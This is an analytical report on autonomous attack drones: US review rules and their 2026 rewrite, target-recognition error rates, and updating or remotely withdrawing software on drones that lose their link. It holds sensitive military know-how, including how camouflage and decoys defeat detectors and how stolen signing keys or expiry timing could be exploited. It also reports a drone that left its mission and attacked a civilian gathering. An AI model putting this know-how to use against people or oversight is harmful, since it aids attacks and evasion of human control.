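In the senior review, the Pentagon decides whether a weapon may choose its own targets. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

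Before development, they check that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that the weapon's reliability has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. They also need a legal review and a plan to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings that could cause failures.

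The officials approve a weapon and the uses planned for it, possibly years before a commander approves a particular attack. Their approval can also become outdated, and the directive is more explicit about this than about outdated approvals of attacks. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Scharre calls this addition to the directive "particularly consequential". In Ukraine, where camouflage, decoys and jamming change constantly, a strict reading of the rule could require new reviews very often.

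Many weapons don't need a review by these officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a drone like the Bumblebee would not need the review if it had no autonomous mode. The exemption also covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt if operators supervise them and they target equipment, not people.

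The 2023 text extended this last exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. A robot that shoots at equipment to defend itself while an operator supervises it no longer needs the senior review, although the operator may be far away and connected only by radio.

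The definition of an operator-supervised weapon offers some protection in that case. Operators must be able to end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, including when the weapon fails, and the directive counts degraded communications as a cause of failure. The most natural reading is that a weapon that keeps firing after jamming has cut off its supervisor is not operator-supervised and so cannot use the exemption, but the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

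The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Scharre calls this in effect an "escape clause from the approval process entirely". The 2012 text excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exclusion, although the directive separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify. An army losing drones to jamming has an obvious claim to urgent need, so the review is easiest to avoid when commanders most want weapons that work without a link.

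Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the new directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. The secrecy strengthens this criticism, since outsiders can't check whether officials have ever refused a weapon for being able to keep selecting targets without a link.

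### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, so that period ended on September 3. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle.

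The memorandum mostly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and it contains no rule on lost communications. But it requires the AI systems the armed forces adopt to be "controllable", defined as people being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. The new directive will have to specify whether controls set before launch are enough or whether "controllable" requires more. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so part of the answer may never become public.

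Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update to the existing directive could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. He credited the current directive with keeping weapons within geographic limits and allowing people to terminate their attacks. These are also the protections that matter most when a link fails.

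In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon. If so, the phrase applies to both the ten drones near Bakhmut and the Bumblebee, and doesn't clarify when an earlier approval stops being valid.

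Congress could write its own rule. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but they have no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Congress has already required the Pentagon to notify its defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may see a new version before the public does.

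No new text appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon has kept working on the force that would use such weapons. The memo Vincent obtained on the Autonomous Warfare Command set dates of December 4 for sending implementation guidance to the armed forces and December 31 for consulting Congress on the powers the command would need.

The explicit lost-communications rule disappeared in 2023, so the main question about the rewrite is whether it keeps the protections that replaced that rule: the review of any weapon with an autonomous mode, the limits on time and area, and the exclusion of whole classes of target from a "specific target group". If the Pentagon dropped that exclusion, an operator could "select" every tank in a district before launch. A drone hunting those tanks without a link would then count as semi-autonomous and skip the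 review.

### Britain and China

American allies have different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. In a joint operation, two armies could lose contact with identical drones and have different instructions on whether the attack may continue.

In its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". People may exercise control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. Britain therefore accepts that an approval given before launch can be enough but, like the United States, does not specify how long the approval lasts.

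China took what looks like a stricter position in a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group. The paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, so a drone without a link would not qualify unless it suspended itself. But an unacceptable weapon must combine five features: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn beyond what people expect. A jammed drone that hunts only tanks has some but not all of these features, so it fits neither category, and China could build it while supporting a ban on unacceptable weapons.

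### Counting changed scenes

Armed forces could replace the invented 30 minutes with measurements, without carrying out any strikes, because reconnaissance drones already film roads, villages and trench lines for hours. An analyst could pick a moment when a crew might have approved an attack, note who was near the target, and check the same spot 36 seconds and 12 minutes later. Repeating this for different places and times of day would show how quickly an approval goes out of date in each. If analysts found no change in 150 comparable cases, they could be about 95% confident that changes occur in fewer than 2% of such cases.

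Attacks in which the pilot had live video until the end would provide a more direct test. Drones on fibre-optic cables are a good source because jamming doesn't interrupt their video. If their pilots call off one attack in 200 because something has changed, losing the link at the same distance matters little, but if they call off one in ten, it matters a great deal. Counting the cancelled attacks would probably understate how often they should be called off, since a pilot under pressure may not notice a civilian or may decide to carry on. The count would also be of little use for assessing flights without contact over 20 kilometres, for which the reconnaissance footage is better.

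Such figures would help a commander set a time limit and help the officials in a senior review judge whether it was reasonable. They would matter less to people who believe that someone must always be able to stop an attack, because that belief does not depend on how often anyone would need to stop one.

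## How reliably do onboard systems recognise targets that no one can check?

Even a recent approval does not help if the drone's software mistakes one object for another after the link fails, when the crew can no longer see what it has selected. How much this matters depends on how often the software is wrong and whether a person looking at the same picture would do better.

### From camera frame to lock-on

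CSIS divides automatic target recognition into detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it. On a small drone, one neural network usually does the first two. Developers train it on pictures in which people have drawn labelled boxes around tanks, lorries or soldiers. In flight, the software shrinks each camera frame to a fixed size, often 640 pixels square, and runs it through the network. The early layers respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels under a hull. The network produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and merges duplicates.

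A second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next. It uses an object's recent movement to predict where the object should appear, then picks the box that fits best. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) cites a comparison on military drone images in which a small network from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, paired with a tracker called ByteTrack, gave the best overall results.

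Bondar reports that Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone follows a high-contrast moving object that its operator has locked on to, without classifying it. The V2U drone, which has no operator, reportedly runs a YOLO object-detection network.

Onboard computers draw on the flight battery, so developers keep the networks small. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested YOLO11n, a standard detector with 2.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Shrinking their camera's frames from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 reduces a person 12 pixels across to two. Cutting each frame into 24 tiles and running the network on each tile keeps the detail, but takes 24 times as much computing. A server could do this for every frame, but a small drone closing on a target may not have time. Simplifying the network may also weaken the fine detail needed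 to find small objects, according to *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026).

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors, in several sizes, on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including tanks. The frames came from unpublished footage shot in France and Norway, so none of the models could have been trained on them. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but all of them had difficulty detecting small objects filmed from the air. The best scored nearly 30% average precision, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100%. The task was easier than a weapon's because the models did not have to tell tanks from civilian cars. But they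 had been trained on civilian pictures, and the researchers conclude that military training data are still crucial. A Ukrainian developer with battlefield footage should therefore get better results.

A working link also lets a second model on the ground check the drone's detections. YOLO11n found about 45% of the people in pictures from mountain searches at locations absent from its training data. When a model on the ground rescored YOLO11n's 16 best candidates from each frame, the figure rose to about 54%. The candidates took up 154 kilobytes per frame, which a jammed drone could not send. The ground model was smaller than YOLO11n but needed more computing per frame, so a better-equipped drone might run the check on board.

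### Where recognition fails

Detectors work best on images like those they were trained on. A new season, landscape, altitude or camera can create a mismatch between training and use, which engineers call *distribution shift*. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) cites older detectors whose performance fell by 30% and 50% when researchers moved them from ground-level to aerial images.

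Smaller changes can also make detectors less reliable. Venkat and Anjali built a very small detector for thermal images that found 32.7% of people when the test frames came from the same recordings as the training frames, but only 12.3% when they came from different recordings. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they had tuned one part of the detector on some of the test frames. In a separate experiment, they set YOLO11n's threshold at one mountain location to allow a chosen rate of false alarms, then used the same threshold elsewhere. The false alarm rate was 1.7 times the intended rate in one run and more than three times in another. A commander therefore can't assume that an error rate measured in one district will be the same in the next.

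Tests miss this problem when they use the same conditions as training. For *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) altered 1,700 drone pictures of military scenes to imitate thermal cameras, night vision and light fog, and trained a separate network for each condition. Even the network trained and tested on simulated fog missed more than two in five of the labelled objects, and more than a third of its detections were wrong.

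A drone could also carry a program that detects when its pictures no longer resemble the training data, an approach that *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) explores. On a disconnected drone, the warning would have to end the attack automatically.

Camouflage is a shift that the enemy causes on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its performance fell substantially when they tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged ones. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data raised average precision by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 points for those under netting, so training can recover much of the lost performance if developers know what to expect. The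 pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart, including the Leopard 2, a German tank that Ukraine uses, and the Russian T-90. A drone that confused those two could attack its own side.

Disguise can defeat a detector that easily finds the object. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied shore cameras that guard against uncrewed attack boats. Patterned patches on the hull hid a boat from the detector in up to 29% of attempts but never made the detector classify the boat as harmless. A physical disguise, however, could get past the camera check. Measuring how fast each boat was closing on the protected site exposed 94–95% of disguised boats that came straight in at 15–20 knots, while a check on speed alone exposed 12%. Together, the two checks also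 flagged 12.3% of innocent pleasure craft.

The opposite problem, recognising civilian vehicles that soldiers use, may be harder. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy to recognise because few other things look like them. But both armies also travel to the front in ordinary cars and vans, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw people in uniform getting in.

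A tracker can also lose its target behind trees or smoke and then lock on to something else. A lorry at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in three seconds out of sight. If it stops under the trees and a bus comes out at the lorry's predicted position, the tracker may lock on to the bus. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) recounts a test in western Ukraine in which a drone kept closing on a car for half an hour, whatever its driver did. But the car was alone, in daylight and always in view, so the test did not show whether the lock would hold in traffic.

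Finally, a detector can be wrong even when its score is high. The score mainly reflects how strongly the picture matches patterns from training, so 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance of being right. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on forest scenes with nobody in them. With a score threshold of 0.25, the model GLIP reported at least one person in every picture and about 21 on average. Raising the threshold removes the weaker detections, but some small objects on the forest floor scored highly as people. For three other models, when the user asked only for people, 63–79% of the false detections overlapped with belongings in the scene. These are general-purpose models that look for whatever a user names, so the figures don't transfer directly to a small network trained on tanks.

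### What a person with a live picture would catch

No published experiment seems to compare people and software on all these failures, so the answers below are judgements:

| Failure | Would a person with a live picture probably catch it? |
|---|---|
| Software labels a bush or tractor as a tank | Yes, if the object is large enough on the screen |
| Snow or new terrain confuses the detector | Usually, since people recognise a lorry in a setting they have never seen |
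| Lock moves from a lorry to a bus | Yes, if the video is current and there is time to abort |
| Software mistakes a friendly tank for an enemy one | Sometimes, from its markings or from knowing where friendly units are |
| Software attacks a good decoy | Often not |
| Software takes a family's van for an army vehicle | Only with other information, such as having watched who got in |

The evidence on decoys is mixed. A CSIS paper lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse both algorithms and operators, but it also credits AI with spotting decoys that deceive the human eye.

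### Eighteen right and twenty wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the objects it flags if few of the objects it inspects are targets. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use an area, 20 of them military, and a detector flags 90% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. It flags 18 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. More than half the vehicles it flags are civilian, although it classifies almost 98% of the 1,000 correctly.

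The result depends heavily on the mix of traffic:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |

If 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, developers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.1% to make 95% of identifications correct. The proportion of military vehicles also affects how far laboratory figures apply in the field. Shuvo and colleagues' pictures contain more than two labelled objects each on average. A road with mostly civilian traffic would give the same network many more chances to raise a false alarm for each real target.

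The result changes when a person selects the targets, because the software no longer has to consider all the traffic. Suppose a pilot picks 100 vehicles on live video and 90 of them are military. If the drone simply follows each one to impact, ten attacks go wrong, plus any in which the tracker switches objects. If the software also has to recognise each vehicle before attacking, with the same error rates as before, it confirms 81 of the military vehicles and, on average, 0.2 of the others. Nearly every attack is then correct, but the software fails to recognise nine military vehicles.

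This assumes that the pilot and the software make unrelated mistakes. If a green lorry carrying flour fooled the pilot, it may well fool the software too. If the software confirmed five of the pilot's ten mistakes, about 6% of the attacks would be wrong.

The pilot's choice helps much less once the drone has lost sight of the target. The drone that loses its link 20 kilometres out has to find the chosen gun again. Its software has a 90% chance of recognising the gun and a 2% chance of mistaking any other vehicle for it. On average, about 69% of its identifications will be wrong if there are 100 other vehicles in the search area, compared with about 4% if there are only two.

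Misses matter too if a commander relies on the software to break off the attack when civilians appear. In the earlier example, software that noticed nine in ten arrivals cut the chance of attacking a changed scene from 33% to about 3%. In Venkat and Anjali's tests, YOLO11n found roughly half the people in the frames, and at that rate the chance would fall only to about 16%. Several looks during the approach should help the software detect someone who is walking, but may not help with someone lying still, such as a civilian taking cover or a wounded soldier. In the researchers' own flights, a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes was among the detectors' 16 best candidates in at most 7.5% of cases.

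### Failures outside the laboratory

A detector can perform far worse in the field than on a benchmark, as one civilian search showed. Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames of drone video from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84% of the people in a standard set of mountain pictures, and 78.6% of its detections there had been correct. On the search footage, according to Venkat and Anjali, it produced no useful lead. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

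Small computers can recognise targets well in narrower conditions. Another team's drone, which carried a Raspberry Pi 4 and an add-on AI chip, found 38 of 42 people hidden by forest and raised one false alert on its planned routes. It flew at about one metre per second at a height of 35 metres and combined many thermal images of people who stayed still, which an attack drone flying at 100 km/h has no time to do.

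Some well-known military accidents had other causes. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also reported that a few weeks earlier a drone boat being towed had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment. Nothing in the account suggests that a boat misidentified an object. The accidents are better evidence that software from different suppliers can fail when combined, a risk that also applies to recognition modules that soldiers attach to other companies' drones.

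The immediate fault in the drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was in navigation, and the drone doesn't seem to have mistaken them for a target. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators sent it to a particular petrol station, a civilian site, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall instead, and The Insider reports that it had failed to get around a building.

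Bondar describes a report that, in May 2025, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. The report does not establish whether the software misclassified civilians as soldiers or whether its developers had set it to attack any such gathering.

### Human error

People make recognition mistakes too. FPV pilots often watch analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution, and they may be tired or under fire. Even with a good picture and a working link, people can make the wrong decision. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white car by drone for hours, wrongly concluded that it was carrying explosives, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

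Better recognition software would not stop a commander who wants to attack civilians. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in two areas of Kherson that appeared to target civilians deliberately.

A person who checks a machine's suggestions may also accept them too readily. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, discuss the concern that military decision-support systems worsen *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and *action bias*, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. They cite earlier research but report no new experiment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

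The value of a human check therefore depends on how often the person disagrees with the machine. In the example with 18 correct and 20 wrong identifications, four errors remain if the crew rejects four in five of the wrong ones, and 16 remain if it rejects one in five.

The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The CSIS success rates can't show whether this is true, because they don't distinguish right targets from wrong ones.

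### A fair comparison

No army or manufacturer appears to have published how often its drones attack the wrong target, either when a pilot chooses the target or when software does. There are also no public figures on how often trackers switch to another object in combat, how often crews reject the software's suggestions, or what share of the vehicles in a typical search area is military. The videos that units release are a poor substitute because units choose which strikes to show.

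A trial on a military range could safely compare how well software and people recognise targets. The organisers would film vehicles and volunteers from drones, knowing what each one was. The footage would include decoys, soldiers in civilian cars, people surrendering, and long stretches with no target. The place and season would be new to the software, and its developers would have to fix its thresholds beforehand. The software would decide alone whether to attack each object. One group of pilots would make the same decisions from video as poor as they get in combat, and another group would also see the software's suggestions. Each arm would need about 1,100 attack decisions to distinguish reliably between wrong-target rates of 2% and 4%.

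Software could match a pilot at keeping a lock on an object that a person has chosen, as in the last kilometre of an attack, and still be dangerous when it has to find a target again after 20 kilometres without contact. The organisers should therefore score the two tasks separately.

Volunteers on a range do not behave exactly like people under fire, so armies would also need to audit real strikes. They could pick strikes at random and give the reconnaissance footage to analysts who do not know whether a pilot or software chose the target. Many cases would remain unclear, particularly when the target was inside a building, and the analysts should report how many.

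## Who can update, correct or withdraw the software on disconnected devices?

Suppose engineers discover that a drone's recognition software labels buses as army lorries when there is snow on the ground. They may be able to retrain it within days, but the correction protects nobody until the drones are running it. Until then, someone has to work out which drones still have the old version, reach them, and perhaps stop crews from flying them. These steps are harder without a communications link, and the armed force and the software supplier may also disagree about who is entitled to take them.

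### How an update reaches a drone

Most updates go through the same seven steps:

| Step | What happens | What an intermittent link changes |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Developers correct the code, or retrain the model on new pictures | Drones that are often out of contact send back few pictures, so the training data under-represent the places where they fly |
| Test | Testers run the new version on recorded footage and on sample drones | They must test upgrades from several old versions, because some drones missed earlier updates |
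| Sign | An authorised person adds a cryptographic signature to the file | No direct effect, but a drone out of contact gets no warning if someone steals the signing key |
| Distribute | Servers send the file over a network, or couriers carry it on memory cards | Transfers break off and have to resume later |
| Check | The drone verifies the signature, the version number and the match with its hardware | The drone can do this alone, but cannot find out whether the makers have since withdrawn that version |
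| Install | The drone stores the new version beside the old one, restarts and tests itself | If the new version fails, the drone must go back to the old one without help |
| Report | The drone sends headquarters its version number | Headquarters has only the last number it received |

A brief contact may be too short to transfer a software update. YOLO11n, a small detector with 2.6 million parameters, is about 5.2 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes 42 seconds at 1 megabit per second, but 69 minutes over a poor link at 10 kilobits per second. Most transfer methods also require the drone to confirm what it has received, which breaks radio silence.

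When crews update attack drones by cable before launch, the main constraint is whether their unit can get the file. If the unit has no connection, sending the file by courier may be faster than waiting to reconnect.

Headquarters also has trouble knowing why a drone has not reported its software version. The drone may be out of contact, in storage, destroyed or captured. If 1,000 drones have not reported, nobody at headquarters can tell how many are still flying with the fault.

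Sheh and colleagues note that the information needed to manage a drone's risks often doesn't get from the manufacturer to the user, except in closely integrated sectors such as defence. A civil user such as a fire service may therefore install an update without knowing how it changes the drone's behaviour.

### What the safeguards cost

A *signed update* is new software with a cryptographic signature that the device checks before installing it. The signer computes the signature from the file with a secret key. The drone stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file. The drone can run this check without a link, so a crew can safely install a file that has passed through many hands. But a valid signature shows only who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, not that the software works. Signing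 also slows local repairs, because a front-line programmer cannot install a fix until a keyholder has signed it. An enemy who stole the secret key could sign software for the whole fleet.

Old versions need a separate safeguard because their signatures remain valid. An enemy who knew of a flaw in version 11 could reinstall that version on a drone already running version 12. To prevent this, the drone keeps a counter that can only go up and rejects any version with a lower number. But if version 12 turns out to be faulty, the crew cannot go back to version 11. Developers then have to reissue the old software as version 13 and get it to every drone.

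*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since September 8, requires the department's software to have mechanisms for "rollback/recovery". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Designers can reconcile this requirement with blocking old versions by raising the version counter only after the new version has completed several flights, although an enemy could still reinstall the old version until then.

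Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if it is faulty. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. It withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An armed force with 5,000 drones could update 50 first and watch them for failures. If the new version fails in one flight in 100, the force has a 63% chance of seeing a failure within 100 flights and a 95% chance within 300. During the trial, the other drones still have the fault that the update was meant to fix. The trial is also likely to use drones that can report back, which tend to fly where jamming is light, so it may miss faults that appear only under heavy jamming.

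Headquarters may also want proof of which version a drone is running, since an enemy who has tampered with the drone can make it report any version number. Headquarters can send the drone a random number, and a protected chip on board combines it with a digital fingerprint of the installed software and signs the result. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. This check needs a two-way link and an extra chip, which is a real expense on a cheap drone. A crew can run the same check by cable before each launch and keep the result as a record.

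### The fleet after a week

Suppose that 5,000 drones have the snow fault, that each has a 30% chance of contact on any day, and that each installs the correction at its first contact. The chance that a drone has had no contact after *n* days is 0.7ⁿ. After a week, this is about 8%, so about 410 drones still run the faulty version. After two weeks, about 34 do.

This is too optimistic, because it assumes that every drone has the same chance of contact each day. If 4,000 drones in quiet areas had a 36% chance and 1,000 in a heavily jammed area had a 6% chance, the average would still be 30%.

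| Days since release | Faulty drones if all have a 30% chance | Faulty drones in quiet areas | Faulty drones in the jammed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 2,560 | 940 |
| 3 | 1,715 | 1,049 | 831 |
| 7 | 412 | 176 | 648 |
| 14 | 34 | 8 | 421 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 156 |

After a week, about 820 drones still have the fault, twice as many as the simple calculation gives. Nearly four in five of them are in the jammed area, where drones are also most likely to lose their link during an attack, leaving the pilot unable to abort it.

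Headquarters may not notice that a fault persists on disconnected drones, because drones in contact send most of the fault reports and are also the first to receive the correction. Reports of misidentified buses could therefore almost stop while hundreds of drones still have the fault.

Mixed software versions also cause problems when drones fly together. If an update changes the format in which drones exchange records of their attacks, drones without the update may be unable to read the new messages, and the group could exceed a shared limit of one attack.

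A spoken order may help sooner than an update. A unit that cannot download a 5-megabyte file may still be told, by radio or courier, to leave automatic targeting switched off in snow. This works only if the crew can switch that function off and obeys the order.

### Software that expires

Headquarters can also withdraw software by disabling it remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it turned up in Chechnya, where the new owners could not use it because someone had locked it remotely. But a command to disable a drone cannot reach it while it is out of contact, and a captor can keep it out of contact.

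Headquarters can withdraw software from a disconnected drone without sending a command if the software is set to expire. The drone counts down from its last renewal, and when the time runs out it will not take off until it receives a new, signed renewal. If renewals last seven days and headquarters stops renewing a faulty version, no drone will launch with that version after a week. Captured drones also stop working when their renewals expire, unless the captor can replace or alter the computer. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons already requires anti-tamper mechanisms that match the harm unauthorised interference could do.

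But expiry grounds the drones that updates fail to reach, even if their software has no fault. With seven-day renewals, 648 of the 1,000 drones in the jammed area would be grounded at any given time. With 30-day renewals, only 156 would be, but a faulty version could keep flying for up to a month. An enemy who knew the renewal period could time an attack for the day after it ended.

Expiry can also cause failures without enemy action. In May 2019 Mozilla accidentally let a security certificate expire, and its Firefox browser disabled most users' add-ons. An armed force that made the same mistake might ground all its drones at once. Someone who stole the key for disabling drones could do this deliberately, as could a supplier that held the key and was in a dispute with its customer. Requiring two organisations to approve a disabling command reduces this risk but slows urgent withdrawals.

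Renewals can reach places that updates cannot, because a signed renewal might be only 100 bytes. Over the poor link that needs 69 minutes to deliver the detector, headquarters could broadcast a separate renewal for each of the 5,000 drones in under seven minutes, without needing replies. It could leave out any drone it believed the enemy had captured. Broadcasting still fails if jamming blocks reception completely, so a force might let local commanders extend the period by hand, though a commander who is short of drones will probably always extend it.

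Designers can also let only part of the software expire. A drone whose renewal has lapsed could still fly under a pilot's control and follow a target that the pilot had locked on to, but it could no longer select targets itself. This seems better for most attack drones, because a unit whose communications are jammed keeps a useful weapon and loses the function that most needs to be up to date. Whichever functions expire, the drone should check the expiry date before take-off, because one that shut down in flight might fall on someone.

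### Weekly retraining and legal review

Developers may want to issue a new model every week or two to keep up with enemy camouflage and decoys. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a *weapons review*, a legal examination of whether international law would prohibit a new or modified weapon in some or all circumstances. US policy requires similar reviews. The lawyers need to know how the weapon behaves, so their conclusion depends on tests of a particular version. Article 36 does not specify how much the software can change before the weapon needs another review.

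Retraining is hard to review because a small change in the training data can affect everything the model does. Adding pictures of snow might make the model worse at recognising buses on wet roads. It might also raise its confidence scores for all vehicles, so that a threshold of 0.95 no longer excludes the mistakes it used to. Testers therefore have to repeat the whole test after each retraining.

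Computers can do much of this quickly. If a test includes 1,100 attack decisions, as in the proposed range trial, and each needs a half-minute clip, there would be about nine hours of footage. Several computers could run both versions of the software on it in an afternoon. But the footage predates the enemy's new camouflage, which is the reason for retraining. Flight trials against that camouflage would be more convincing but much slower.

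The Department of War's instruction describes software as "never done" and treats testing as a continuous part of development instead of a final step. It covers firmware and the software embedded in devices, but exempts research and prototypes until they go into use. The preferred procurement route under the instruction is a fast one called the Software Acquisition Pathway. Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) confirms that weapon systems can use this route. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway is sufficient for AI, which depends on data and models that keep changing.

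The instruction's rules on AI-assisted programming affect only some drone updates. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that staff could be held accountable if something goes wrong. The review rule would apply if an AI tool rewrote the code that keeps a drone inside its permitted area. It is less useful for a retrained detector, because nobody can judge millions of new parameters by reading them.

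For AI models, the more important part of the instruction requires the armed forces to set performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously while the system operates. To monitor drones that are out of contact, the force would have to rely on recordings, but many attack drones destroy their recordings on impact.

Approving a range of changes in advance can make reviews faster. US regulators already do this for AI medical devices. The maker submits a plan describing the changes and how it will test them, and changes that follow the approved plan do not need a new application. For a drone, lawyers could agree in advance that developers may add pictures of known tanks under new camouflage if the model passes a fixed set of tests. Adding people as a target type, lowering the required score, or letting software select targets that a pilot used to select would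 need a new review.

Small changes can still add up. After 20 updates, a drone might behave quite differently from the version the lawyers approved, even if each update stayed within the plan. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the approved one as well as with the previous one.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would set criteria for testing autonomous weapons and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help developers find what needs correcting. But the office that would have to ensure the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a two-thirds cut in the Pentagon's budget request.

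### OpenAI's cloud and Anthropic's limits

A company that supplies a model may want some control over it after delivery. In 2026 two American developers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, took different approaches to this issue with the Pentagon. Their models are much larger than the detectors on today's small drones, but the issue is the same for any supplier of drone software.

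OpenAI agreed in February to supply models to the US military for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the models run only on cloud servers and not on edge devices, where the military might use them in autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI runs and can update its own safety checks on those servers, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. It argues that this arrangement makes its limits on use easier to enforce than a usage policy alone would.

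OpenAI keeps control of its models because every user needs a link to its servers. It therefore has good grounds for saying that this arrangement could not power a fully autonomous drone under jamming. The arrangement gives less assurance about what happens before launch, because a cloud model could help staff draw up a list of targets that a drone running separate software could then attack on its own.

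The contract prohibits the military from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause forbids less than OpenAI's stated limit, which bars any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive should not loosen the clause.

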